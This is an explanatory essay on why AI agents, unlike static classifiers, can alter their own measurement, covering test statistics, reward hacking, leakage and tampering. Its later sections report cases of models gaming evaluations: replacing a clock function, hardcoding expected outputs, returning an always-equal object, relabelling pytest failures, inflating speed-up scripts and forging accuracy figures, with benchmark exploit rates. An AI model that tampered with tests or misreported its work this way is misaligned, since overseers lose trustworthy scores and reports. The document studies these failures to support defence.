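# AI agents that can alter their own measurement, and why static classifiers cannot

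## How a classifier is tested and how an agent is tested

In machine learning, an evaluation runs a model on chosen inputs and scores its outputs against the desired ones. Researchers use the scores to rank models, and companies use them to decide which model to release. Both uses assume that the test stays the same while the model takes it.

A static classifier cannot alter its own measurement, because during its test it only maps each given input to a label. For example, it takes a photograph and outputs the label "frog". An agent is a model that uses tools in a sequence of steps, each depending on the results of the last. It can open files, run programs and write new ones, and sometimes it can write to the program that computes its score. It can then raise its score either by doing the task better or by altering the measurement.

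Following one task through both kinds of test shows where the difference comes from. The task is to sort small photographs into ten categories.

### Scoring an image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, that is widely used to test image classifiers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images for each of ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Random guessing therefore gets about 10% right. The test images are "held out", meaning that developers don't train the classifier on them, so the score measures how well it classifies new images.

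In one version of the data, each image and its label take up 3,073 bytes. The first byte is the label, a number from 0 to 9, and the other 3,072 are the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The label and the pixels are in the same file, and only the scoring code separates them, by setting the label aside and passing the pixels to the network.

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example of code that scores a classifier. The code runs the network on the test images in batches of 128. The network returns ten numbers for each image, one per class, and the code takes the class with the largest number as the prediction. It then calculates the percentage of predictions that match the labels. One setting discards the last, incomplete batch, so the code scores 9,984 images instead of 10,000. This hardly affects the result, but a classifier's accuracy is whatever the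 scoring code computes, so it depends on choices made by whoever wrote that code.

The person who runs the test holds the images, the labels and the code, and records the result. For each image, the network receives 3,072 numbers and returns ten. It never receives the label and cannot write to the disk. Its output for one image does not affect which image it receives next.

### Scoring an agent that improves the classifier

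MLAgentBench is a set of 13 tasks in which an agent does the work of a machine-learning researcher. In one task, the agent must improve a working but mediocre CIFAR-10 classifier. Its workspace (the files and programs it can read or change) contains a folder of data and a script, train.py, that defines the network, trains it and prints its accuracy. Under the instructions, the agent may train for at most ten passes through the data and must save its final predictions for the test images in submission.csv.

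A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs it, and carries out and records its test. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks and grades the results. The guide adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its agent harness together.

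One complete run on one task, from the first step to the score, is an episode. Huang and colleagues describe each step of it in three parts:

1. The agent takes the current workspace and its memory of earlier steps, and produces a written rationale and an action. The available actions include listing, reading, writing, copying and editing files, running any Python script, and declaring a final answer.
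2. The environment carries out the action. In their notation, (s_t, o_t) = Env(s_{t−1}, a_t): the old workspace s_{t−1} and the action a_t yield a new workspace s_t and an observation o_t, such as the contents of a file or the output of a script.
3. The agent adds the observation to its memory, and the next step begins.

Most runs could last up to 50 actions or five hours. Each action can change the files in the workspace, and everything afterwards takes place in that changed workspace. The classifier's CIFAR-10 test has no equivalent to this.

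In one run, an agent built on Claude v1.0, a 2023 model, listed the files, read train.py and drew up a plan. The unmodified script gave a test accuracy of 52.53%. Tripling the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network, made the results much worse. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave 49.34%. The agent then increased the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in the network's early layers, and accuracy rose to 64.31%. It saved and submitted that version's predictions.

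This work was honest and, by today's standards, very modest. But the function that computed the 64.31% was in the same script as the network, a few dozen lines further down. The agent could use the same tool to add filters to the network or to make the function return 99 whatever the network predicted. In both cases, it would then run the script and read a higher number.

Huang and colleagues took the official result from a separate evaluator that scored submission.csv, not from that number, so tampering with the function in train.py would have distorted only the agent's own readings. The starter files usually leave out the test labels, but the printed CIFAR-10 script computes test accuracy itself, which requires them. An agent could therefore have copied those labels into a perfect submission.

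Other designs let the agent change even more. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures this kind of cheating in a workspace where the agent may edit the evaluation script as well as the training script and the data. The running example from here on is a similar workspace containing CIFAR-10. Some benchmarks try to prevent such edits through instructions. Under the prompt in *FML-bench* (2025), another test of machine-learning agents, the agent may not change files on a read-only list and must instead propose a wrapper or a configuration flag. An agent can still break such a rule if the file permissions allow it.

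### The parts of a measurement

A test score depends on five things being sound: the inputs, the answers, the scorer, the record of the result, and the rule that determines what is tested next. The scorer is the code, model or person that turns the result of an episode into a score. The table marks which of these each system can reach, assuming for the agent that the whole test lies inside a workspace with no access restrictions.

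| Part of the measurement | Static classifier | Agent in an unlocked workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (the test images) | Receives them, cannot change them | Can read, replace or delete them |
| Answers (the labels) | No access | Can read or change them |
| Scorer (the code that counts matches) | No access; supplies only the predictions | Can edit or replace it |
| Record (printed accuracy, logs, results file) | No access | Can edit it, and often writes part of it |
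| Rule for what is tested next | No access | Chooses which version to run and which to submit |

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave a similar list in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent using a score, the reward, for how well it is doing. In their setting, a second network, the reward model, learns from human feedback to give the scores. They noted that an agent might interfere with the feedback, the observations that the reward model judges, the reward model's code, or the place in the computer's memory that holds the reward. These correspond fairly closely to the answers, the inputs, the scorer and the record.

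When an agent is tested, a script may compute the score while the agent records it, so the record can be wrong even when the score is right. *FML-bench* instructs the agent to record the changes and results of each step. In one MLAgentBench run, the agent's notes gave a baseline of 51.80% and then reported 26.35% as an improvement on it. The script had computed both figures correctly, and the mistake in the notes was apparently simple confusion. Anthropic makes the same separation with a booking agent. The transcript may end with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

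The rule for what is tested next is a less obvious item. During a CIFAR-10 test the list of images is fixed, so the classifier cannot influence which image comes next. Over the years, though, researchers used CIFAR-10 scores to decide what to test next. They kept the designs that scored well, varied them, and tested the variants on the same 10,000 images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) calls it plausible that this has adapted classifiers to the CIFAR-10 test set more than to ImageNet, a larger image collection on which tuning takes far more computation. In the episode above, the agent itself made that decision when it saw 49.34%, dropped that version and tried another. Nothing is improper about this, since the task asks for it, but it means that the agent's own steps decide which measurements take place.

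### Proxy, shortcut, reward hacking, tampering, leakage

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they actually want. For example, accuracy on the 10,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set is a proxy for the ability to recognise animals and vehicles. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the gap between the true value of an output and its proxy value as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the true value and r̃ is the value that the proxy assigns. This gap becomes a problem when training or search pushes towards outputs with a high r̃ and a low r*.

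A shortcut is a feature or method that scores well on the proxy without doing the intended task. Static classifiers use many shortcuts. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) repeatedly blanked out the pixels that contributed least to a trained network's classification, until 95% of each CIFAR-10 image was gone and about 51 of its 1,024 pixels remained. The resulting images look like scattered dots to a person, but the networks classified them as accurately as the full images and with slightly higher confidence on average.

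The selection of dots may itself reveal something about the image's class, because the network that chose them had the whole picture. The results partly support this objection. The network used to choose the dots classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly, while three other networks managed only 25.8% to 29.2% on the same images. But when Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on such dots, these did almost as well as the first network on test images reduced in the same way, and the researchers conclude that the patterns are real regularities of the dataset. In either case, the measurement was intact. The labels were correct and the code counted properly, yet the score was a poor guide to whether the network could recognise a frog.

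Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task as intended. Suppose an agent has to write a sorting program and the tests check three lists. A program that recognises those lists and returns stored answers passes every test without sorting anything. The words "as intended" matter because an unexpected solution can also be a good one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but in the company's view it had found a better solution for the customer.

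Tampering is reward hacking in which the agent changes the measurement itself: the tests, the scorer, the records or the scorer's inputs. The plainest case in the CIFAR-10 workspace is an edit to the evaluation script that makes it print 99% for any network. Leike and colleagues contrast tampering with reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing it. They recommend a more accurate reward model to prevent gaming. Tampering may require stronger protection for the software and hardware that produce the reward, because even a perfectly accurate scorer doesn't help once the agent has replaced it. In 2018 they considered the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and left open whether it would become a problem in practice.

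Leakage is the use of answers or test data that should have been out of reach. For instance, an agent might add the 10,000 test images and their labels to the training data. The network then memorises them, and its accuracy comes out far too high even though the scorer counts correctly. Leakage involves reading the test files but not changing them.

### The same kind of network

None of this requires the agent to contain machinery that classifiers lack. One task in Atinafu and Cohen's workspace is to improve a classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative. That classifier is a small DistilBERT language model, and the agents run on two other language models, TinyLlama and Qwen. All three are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

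Each call of a language model maps an input to an output, much as the image classifier does. If an engineer gives Qwen one sentence at a time and the scoring code reads a single word from its output, "positive" or "negative", Qwen is a static classifier during that test. If the engineer puts the same model, with the same weights, into a harness that runs its text as commands and feeds the results into the next call, Qwen is an agent and can reach any file the commands can reach.

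## What a fixed test guarantees and what an agent can take away

Someone who tests a classifier on 10,000 photographs usually wants to know how well it will sort other photographs later. A different 10,000 would have given a slightly different score, so part of any score is luck. On a fixed test, we can calculate a limit on how much luck is likely to affect the score if the test items are independent random draws from a single source and nobody used them to build or choose the classifier.

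### How far luck can move a score

Let n be the number of test items, M the accuracy measured on them, and A the accuracy that the classifier would reach over everything the source could supply. Each item contributes a 1 if the classifier gets it right and a 0 if it doesn't, and M is the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, then gives, for any margin ε:

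P(|M − A| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

The left side is the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than ε. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence. With 10,000 items, ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a classifier scores 90%, its accuracy over the whole source is very likely between 88.6% and 91.4%. With 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

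The formula has no term for the classifier, so the margin is the same for a huge network that nobody understands and a short list of rules. Most of machine learning relies on this fact. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that practitioners mostly do without formal guarantees for their learning algorithms and instead set aside part of the data at random and trust the score on it.

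A company that tests many classifiers and publishes the best one needs a wider margin, because the best score is probably partly luck. Blum and Hardt (2015) add up the risks in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions. The chance that at least one of k scores is off by more than ε is at most k times the chance for a single score, so the bound becomes 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For 10,000 items, the margin is 2.3 points with 1,000 classifiers and only 3.0 points with a million, because it depends on the logarithm of k. The bound holds only if the company chooses all the classifiers before it sees any of their scores.

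### Using the same test again and again

Developers usually look at a score, change the classifier, and test it again on the same items. The new classifier then depends on the old score, which depends on the test items, so the classifier is no longer independent of them. Dwork and colleagues list several ordinary practices that have this effect: tuning a model's settings, selecting which variables to use, deciding when to stop training, and entering a competition many times.

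An invented example shows how much damage this can do. A test has 10,000 items and two classes, and someone submits 1,000 lists of coin flips as answers. Each list scores close to 50%. The person reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 lists on each item. The combined list should get about 60% of this test right, but it will still get only 50% of new items right. The test score is therefore off by about 10 points, while the bound for 1,000 classifiers chosen in advance allows 2.3.

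The person in the example learned only whether each submission scored above or below 50%, but this was enough because the answers add up. Dwork and colleagues point out that k yes/no answers can lead an analyst to at most 2^k different final classifiers, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. Ten answers allow 1,024 final classifiers, which gives a margin of 2.3 points on 10,000 items, about the same as for 1,000 classifiers chosen in advance. A thousand answers allow 2^1000 final classifiers, and the margin grows to 18.7 points. The 10 points gained from the coin flips fall within that margin.

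This way of counting also suggests a remedy, which is to release less information. Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Since a score can improve by that margin only so many times before it reaches 100%, participants learn little about the test items however often they submit. The possible error of the best score then grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n. Under the method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, it grows with the square root of k. Dwork and colleagues propose a similar method, in which an analyst works freely on the training data and uses the test set only to check results. If a result holds up on the test set, the analyst is told only that it does. If it doesn't, the analyst gets the test-set value with random noise added.

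Reusing a test apparently distorts scores less in practice than the theory permits. When Blum and Hardt deliberately attacked Kaggle's scoring method, its accuracy fell quickly as the number of submissions rose. But in the files of a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and the errors were mostly of the size that chance alone would produce. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports results on new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, collected by following the original procedures. Classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but those with higher scores on the old test generally scored higher on the new one too. The paper attributes the drop mainly to slightly harder images. Honest tuning seems to distort scores much less than deliberate attempts to exploit the leaderboard.

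### The right score for the wrong reason

All of these margins concern A, the accuracy on more items from the same source. Whether A is worth knowing depends on the source. For example, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images. Pneumonia was more common in some of the hospitals than in others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis fairly well even though they had nothing to do with the lungs.

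A hypothetical test set holds 5,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 90% of the patients have pneumonia, and 5,000 from hospital B, where 10% do. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" for every image with A's marker and "healthy" for every image with B's marker scores 90%. Hoeffding's bound still applies, so the classifier will get between 88.6% and 91.4% right on further X-rays from the same mixture. But it misses every case of pneumonia in hospital B. In a third hospital, where half the patients are ill and the marker is new, it does no better than guessing.

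The scoring was correct. A larger test set from the same two hospitals would only confirm the 90% more precisely. Delzer and Bender explain that test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data because both come from the same collection, so accuracy stays high throughout development. It drops when the classifier is used somewhere those correlations are different or absent.

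They also produced the effect on purpose. They added a watermark to the corner of each photograph in a set of faces and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. They then trained a network to tell smiling from not smiling and drew heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to its answers. The watermark contributed strongly, and for some of the smiling faces the network ignored the shape of the mouth completely.

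Finding such a flaw requires knowledge that the test set lacks. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) supply it with altered images in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. A program changes an image just enough to flip the classifier's answer, and a "teacher", who may be a human expert, judges whether the change touched the feature that matters. If the program can turn "smiling" into "not smiling" by fading the watermark, the teacher rejects the change. The share of changes the teacher accepts then guides the choice of model. It replaces accuracy on held-out data, which Bender and colleagues call a poor guide when the held-out images share the flaw.

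A classifier's score can also mislead because a person interferes with the data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for the eye to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In data poisoning, someone slips doctored examples into the training data. One possible result is a backdoor, where the classifier behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. These attacks can make a test score badly wrong, but the classifier takes no part in them. It receives the doctored data as it receives any other data, and the defence consists of keeping a person away from the files. (After deployment a classifier can shift its own future data, because people react to its decisions, but this happens outside the test.)

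An agent can combine the two roles. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent might learn to produce adversarial examples for the reward model that scores it. This would be harder for the agent than for the usual attacker, who can feed in any image, because the agent has to bring about the misleading situation through its own actions in its environment. The reward model would still be intact, and the agent would only have found inputs that the model scores wrongly. An agent with write access could change the reward model instead of looking for such inputs.

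### Splitting the error in two

Three quantities are enough to keep these cases apart. R is the reported score, the number that people read at the end. M is the score that an untouched scorer would give to the same work, meaning the scorer as the testers set it up, with the inputs and answers that they supplied. V is what people actually want to know, expressed on the same scale, such as accuracy on the patients whom the hospital will really treat. Then:

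R − V = (R − M) + (M − V)

R − M is the integrity error and M − V is the validity error. The equation only adds and subtracts M, but it separates two errors that have different causes and need different fixes.

A faulty scorer that nobody has tampered with produces a validity error. The CIFAR-10 script from the previous section would drop the last 16 images even in an untouched run, so the omission affects M and R equally. Leakage is also a validity error, because if an agent trains its network on the test images, an untouched scorer gives the network the same inflated score.

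The validity error M − V is the sum of M − A, which comes from chance, and A − V, which comes from the choice of test. Hoeffding's bound covers M − A, and adding test items shrinks it. The hospital markers cause an error in A − V, and adding more items of the same kind does not change that error.

When other people run a fixed test on a classifier, the integrity error is zero by construction, because the classifier supplies only its predictions. The classifier can't make the score wrong, though a careless tester or an intruder still could.

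No statistical bound on R − M exists for an agent with write access. The probability in Hoeffding's inequality refers to the random draw of test items, and an edit to the scoring script isn't a random draw. If the agent makes the script print 99, it prints 99 whether the test has 10,000 images or ten million. Repeating the test doesn't help if the agent makes the same edit each time. Fifty runs that all report 99 have no spread, so their error bars would have zero width even though the score is false.

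The work on reused test sets goes surprisingly far, but it doesn't close this gap. Blum and Hardt's guarantee holds even if the person submitting to their leaderboard is hostile, submits any number of times, and bases each submission on everything learned so far. It would also cover an agent that works in many steps, as long as the agent can only submit answers and read the scores. Dwork and colleagues state the key assumption, that each step of the analysis takes a fixed dataset "which remains unchanged over the course of the analysis". Both papers limit what an analyst can learn from the test data, but neither deals with an analyst who can write to the data, or who can open the leaderboard's code and change the stored best score.

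The table applies the split to four invented cases, with values in percentage points. The first is the X-ray classifier in the third hospital. In the other three, an agent has to improve a CIFAR-10 network and can edit the evaluation script.

| Invented case | R | M | V | Integrity error (R − M) | Validity error (M − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads the hospital markers | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
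| Agent improves the network honestly | 64 | 64 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent trains the network on the test images | 99 | 99 | 60 | 0 | 39 |
| Agent makes the script print 99 | 99 | 64 | 60 | 35 | 4 |

The agent that trains on the test images and the agent that edits the script both report a score of 99, and their networks are equally good on real photographs. But the two problems need different fixes. If the testers collect 10,000 new photographs and rerun the evaluation in the same workspace, the network that memorised the old images falls to somewhere in the sixties, while the edited script still prints 99. If they instead keep the old photographs and restore the original script, the script-editing agent's score drops to 64, and the network that memorised the images still scores 99.

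An agent with write access may change nothing, as the honest agent in the table does. Then R equals M, as it does for the classifier. But a tester who has only R cannot know that R equals M, and has to check the files or rely on what the agent is likely to do.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Researchers disagree about whether tampering is a separate problem or a more extreme form of an old one. Leike and colleagues treat it as separate from reward gaming, which leaves the reward function intact. In their Atari example of gaming, researchers trained a reward model to score play, froze it, and trained a new agent to maximize that score. The agent's score from the reward model (M in the notation above) kept rising while its actual game score (V) plummeted. Leike and colleagues think gaming is solvable in principle, since people can keep correcting the reward model while the agent learns,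 but they call it an open question whether this will work well enough in practice.

The split supports them on this point. A better scorer brings M closer to V and does nothing about R − M.

One of their examples shows that the line between tampering and gaming is harder to draw than it looks. In *Super Mario World*, a player can get the console to run arbitrary code by making certain moves inside the game, so an agent that only presses buttons could in theory write itself a higher score. This would be tampering, but the agent would do it by exploiting a flaw through ordinary play, which resembles gaming. The agent would have found write access that nobody gave it, so a list of permissions is only a first guess at what an agent can change.

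*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic difficulty. One of its datasets consists of short programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" take actions around a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements then check whether the diamond is still there: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but an equally hard rock remains, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always pass, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

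Roger and colleagues observe that the same events in the vault can count as gaming or tampering, depending on what the developers wrote down as the reward. If the reward is for the appearance of a diamond in the vault, this is gaming, because the program earned the reward fairly under a badly chosen rule. If the reward is for an actual diamond, this is tampering, because something interfered with the inputs to the reward.

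The same difficulty affects M, because somebody has to decide what "untouched" means. Suppose the testers had defined the official score as whatever the script prints at the end of the run. When the agent made the script print 99, the edited script would then be the scorer. M would be 99, the integrity error would be zero, and its 35 points would move into the validity error, raising it from 4 to 39 and leaving the total unchanged. The split is still useful, but the testers have to define the scorer before the run by recording which files, inputs and answers belong to it. They also have to record exceptions, because an agent whose job is to update outdated tests must edit them, and those edits are not tampering.

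Roger and colleagues nevertheless see a practical difference between tampering and the shortcuts that classifiers take. Researchers can often find examples where a shortcut fails and label them correctly. For instance, a doctor can look at the X-rays from hospital B again. But when a system tampers with a measurement, researchers have only that measurement in the cases where it is wrong. This argument is strongest for the systems Roger and colleagues have in mind, whose actions people no longer understand. It is weaker for a small coding workspace, where the testers can keep a clean copy of the script and compare.

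Wang and colleagues put gaming and tampering on a single scale. Their survey treats wordy answers, flattery, invented reasoning and edited tests as ways of exploiting the same gap between an output's true value and its proxy value. Their explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, is that a scorer reduces many qualities to one number, so very different pieces of work, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. They sort the resulting exploits into four levels and expect models to move up the levels as they become more capable. The last column of the table adds the kind of error each level produces.

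| Level | What the model exploits | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to go with high scores | Padding an answer because raters prefer long ones | Validity |
| Representation | Work that looks the same to the scorer as good work | A made-up line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer | Validity |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the particular judge | Formatting that triggers a language-model judge's approval | Mostly validity |
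| Environment | The tools, tests, logs and sensors around the task | Rewriting a test so that it always passes | Integrity, with exceptions |

The X-ray classifier would fit at the feature level, so the lower end of the scale can include static classifiers. Some cases are borderline. Suppose an agent hides an instruction in its answer for a language-model judge to award full marks. Nobody has edited the judge, but the hidden text works much like an edit to the judge's instructions, so either label is defensible.

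The environment level includes more than tampering. Wang and colleagues use it both for agents that rewrite a test and for agents that hard-code the outputs the test expects. Hard-coding leaves the test unchanged, so even an untouched scorer would give a wrong result, which makes this a validity error. The number of cases the survey assigns to this level therefore can't be used on its own to measure how often agents tamper.

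Agents may not climb from level to level, either, because access matters as well as ability. In the CIFAR-10 workspace, making a function return 99 takes less skill than improving the network, so a weak agent that can edit the file can start at the highest level. But the survey is right about the common cause. A training process that rewards R will reinforce whatever raised R, whether that was better work, a shortcut or an edit, and the value of R alone is not enough to tell these apart.

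Both sides are partly right, but about different things. The pressure towards higher scores is the same for a shortcut and an edited script, so the survey's single scale fits that pressure. The guarantee differs in kind, because a tester can reduce the chance error in M by adding test items, but no number of items reduces R − M.

Giving an agent less access limits how much it can alter the score. If it can change the labels of only 1% of the test images, it can move the score by at most one percentage point, whether the test has 10,000 images or a million. If it can write to the script that prints the score, it can make the script report any number.

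## Changing the tests or the scorer

Several programs process a coding agent's work to produce a score, and the agent can falsify the score at any of these steps. A test suite runs the agent's code and compares the outputs with expected values, calling other functions, such as those that read the computer's clock or decide whether two values are equal. Further code turns the comparisons into a metric, such as the percentage of tests passed, and a final program reads the metric and records the result.

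### From the edit to the false score

A test usually calls a function and compares the result with an expected one. For example, it might check that is_prime(7) returns "true". If the agent's function returns "false", the test fails. The agent can fix the function, but it can also change the expected result to "false", delete the test, or mark it to be skipped. After any of these edits, the test program correctly reports that nothing failed. The score then shows only that the code agrees with the edited tests, and any code can pass tests written to match it.

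*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this test-oracle tampering, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is right. The term also covers edits to stored sample outputs and to the data that tests load. In one case the paper describes, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, acknowledged an instruction not to modify the tests but still wrote a new file into the test folder.

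An agent can also leave the test file unchanged and alter something the file calls. A speed test, for example, reads the clock before and after a program runs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's model o3 replaced the time function to deceive the scoring code. If the replacement returns the same time at both readings, the scorer calculates a running time of zero, however slow the program is.

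The code that computes the metric is a more direct target. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, illustrates this with an agent that has to make a matrix multiplication four times faster. A script measures the speed-up, which is the original program's time divided by the new program's time. The agent cuts the number of repetitions from ten to two and adds 50 milliseconds to the original program's time. If both programs really take 10 milliseconds, the true speed-up is 1, but the script now divides 60 by 10 and reports 6. In Thaman's example, the script reports 5.1, of which 4.7 comes from the edits. (Thaman reconstructed this example from patterns that recurred in real runs, so it isn't a record of any one run.)

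Finally, the agent can interfere with the program that reads the result. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, where 0 means success. Some harnesses read only this number, so if the agent's code ends the test program with a 0 before the first test has run, the harness records a pass. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in pytest, a widely used test program for Python. Pytest loads configuration files from the folder it tests, including files that the agent wrote. The tests still run and make the correct comparisons, but functions in such a file can relabel failed tests as passed before pytest reports them.

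A clean copy of the scorer doesn't solve the problem if the scorer runs the agent's code inside its own process, because the clean copy loads the same code, which replaces the clock or relabels the failures again. To find the untouched score M, the testers have to keep the agent's code away from the scorer's functions. The strict evaluator in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* does this without pytest. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function on the test inputs, converts each output to text and compares that text with the expected answer. A program that exits early fails because it returns no answer.

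### Where tampering ends

Hardcoding leaves the tests and the scorer unchanged. In a case from *ImpossibleBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was repairing Sphinx, a program that produces software documentation. It wrote code that looks for the exact attribute name used in a test and supplies the text the test expects. An unaltered scorer would record the same pass, just as it would record the same 90% for the X-ray classifier that relied on hospital markers.

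Leakage doesn't affect the scorer either. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for the identifiers of certain requests, which takes about eight tool calls. An o3 agent listed the files, found an index that already contained the identifiers, and copied them in two calls. The answer was correct, so any scorer would accept it. The agent found the index by itself during the test, whereas test images end up in a static classifier's training data because someone else put them there.

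A case involving GPT-5 is harder to classify. A faulty Django test required one value to equal two different strings. Python lets programmers define what "equals" means for a new type of object, so GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that equals every string. It changed no test, and its work would pass a clean copy of the test, which suggests a validity error. But the comparison that should have judged the work now runs code that GPT-5 wrote, so the label depends on whether the testers counted the comparison rule as part of the scorer. The strict evaluator compares text, so it would fail this object.

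| What the agent does | Does the scorer change? | Does a clean copy still record a pass? | Counterpart in a static classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a test's expected result | Yes | No | None |
| Replaces the clock or relabels failures while the scorer runs | Yes | Yes, if it loads the agent's code | None |
| Returns an object that equals everything | Disputed | Yes, unless it compares text | None |
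| Hardcodes the answers to visible tests | No | Yes | Relying on a feature that happens to fit the test items |
| Finds and copies the answers | No | Yes | Training on the test items |

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman measured how often agents exploit an evaluation when an honest solution is available. The study covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model had 15 minutes per task in a sandbox with a command line, Python and file access, but no network. The prompt didn't mention monitoring or cheating.

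The four families of tasks are preparing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which agents did both as separate tasks and in chains where later steps needed the results of earlier ones. As in many public benchmarks, the workspace contained scoring scripts and files related to the answers.

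Every run received two separate scores. A grader outside the environment recomputed the results on hidden data to see whether the work was correct. Fixed rules then searched the log of commands and file accesses for six kinds of exploit:

- leakage, such as copying from the index of identifiers;
- tampering with scoring scripts, protected files or the functions they use;
- sequence manipulation, which means skipping required steps and often forging their results;
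- proxy gaming, such as a nearly empty report that satisfies a weak format check;
- special-casing, Thaman's term for hardcoding and similar tricks;
- denial of evaluation, where the agent crashes or stalls the grader to avoid a low score.

The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one exploit. The hard variants have more data and tighter limits, but offer the same opportunities to cheat.

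| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Hard variants (%) | Most common exploits on standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | Leakage |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | Leakage |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 | Leakage |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 | Leakage, proxy gaming |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 | Sequence manipulation, proxy gaming |
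| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 | Leakage, special-casing |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 | Sequence manipulation, proxy gaming |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 | Tampering, sequence manipulation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 | Sequence manipulation, tampering |

These percentages rest on few runs. Each model did 35 chains and 40 task instances, ten per family. Thaman counts every separately scored step as one observation. If each instance has six steps, there are 275 observations per model (240 steps plus 35 chains), which fits the published 95% intervals. DeepSeek-V3's 0.6% would then be about two exploits (interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's 13.9% would be about 38 (interval 10.0% to 18.5%). The two Claude 4.5 models had no exploits, but their true rates could be as high as 1.3%.

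The intervals are also calculated as if each step were independent, but steps in the same family resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The data are enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom, but not to rank o3-mini against o4-mini.

Some of the reported rates are too low for the stated sample size. With 275 observations per model, each of the four families has only about 70, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%. Yet the paper lists rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 in all four families. These small percentages deserve little weight until someone can check them against the raw runs.

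The rules that label exploits are sometimes wrong. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is higher than the measured exploit rates of eight of the 13 models.

Tampering made up 19% of the exploits, behind sequence manipulation with 31% and leakage with 24%. These percentages don't support a caption in the paper that lists tampering as the second most common category. The rates in the table imply roughly 160 exploits on standard tasks across all 13 models. If the 19% applies to these, about 30 were tampering, or just under 1% of all observations. Tampering was one of the two most common categories for only four models: o1, o3, o4-mini and R1-Zero.

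The share also depends on how Thaman sorted the runs. When a run triggered several categories, tampering took precedence as the main label, which may raise its share. But Thaman counted forged results as sequence manipulation, although some are false records and so are tampering as defined here. In one example, R1-Zero skipped training a model, made up plausible accuracy figures and saved an empty file in place of the model.

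Tampering is worth treating separately even if it is uncommon, because an edited scorer needs a different repair from a leaked answer. But the 19% figure matters for setting priorities, since most of the exploits in this benchmark would have been possible in a workspace where the agent couldn't change the scorer.

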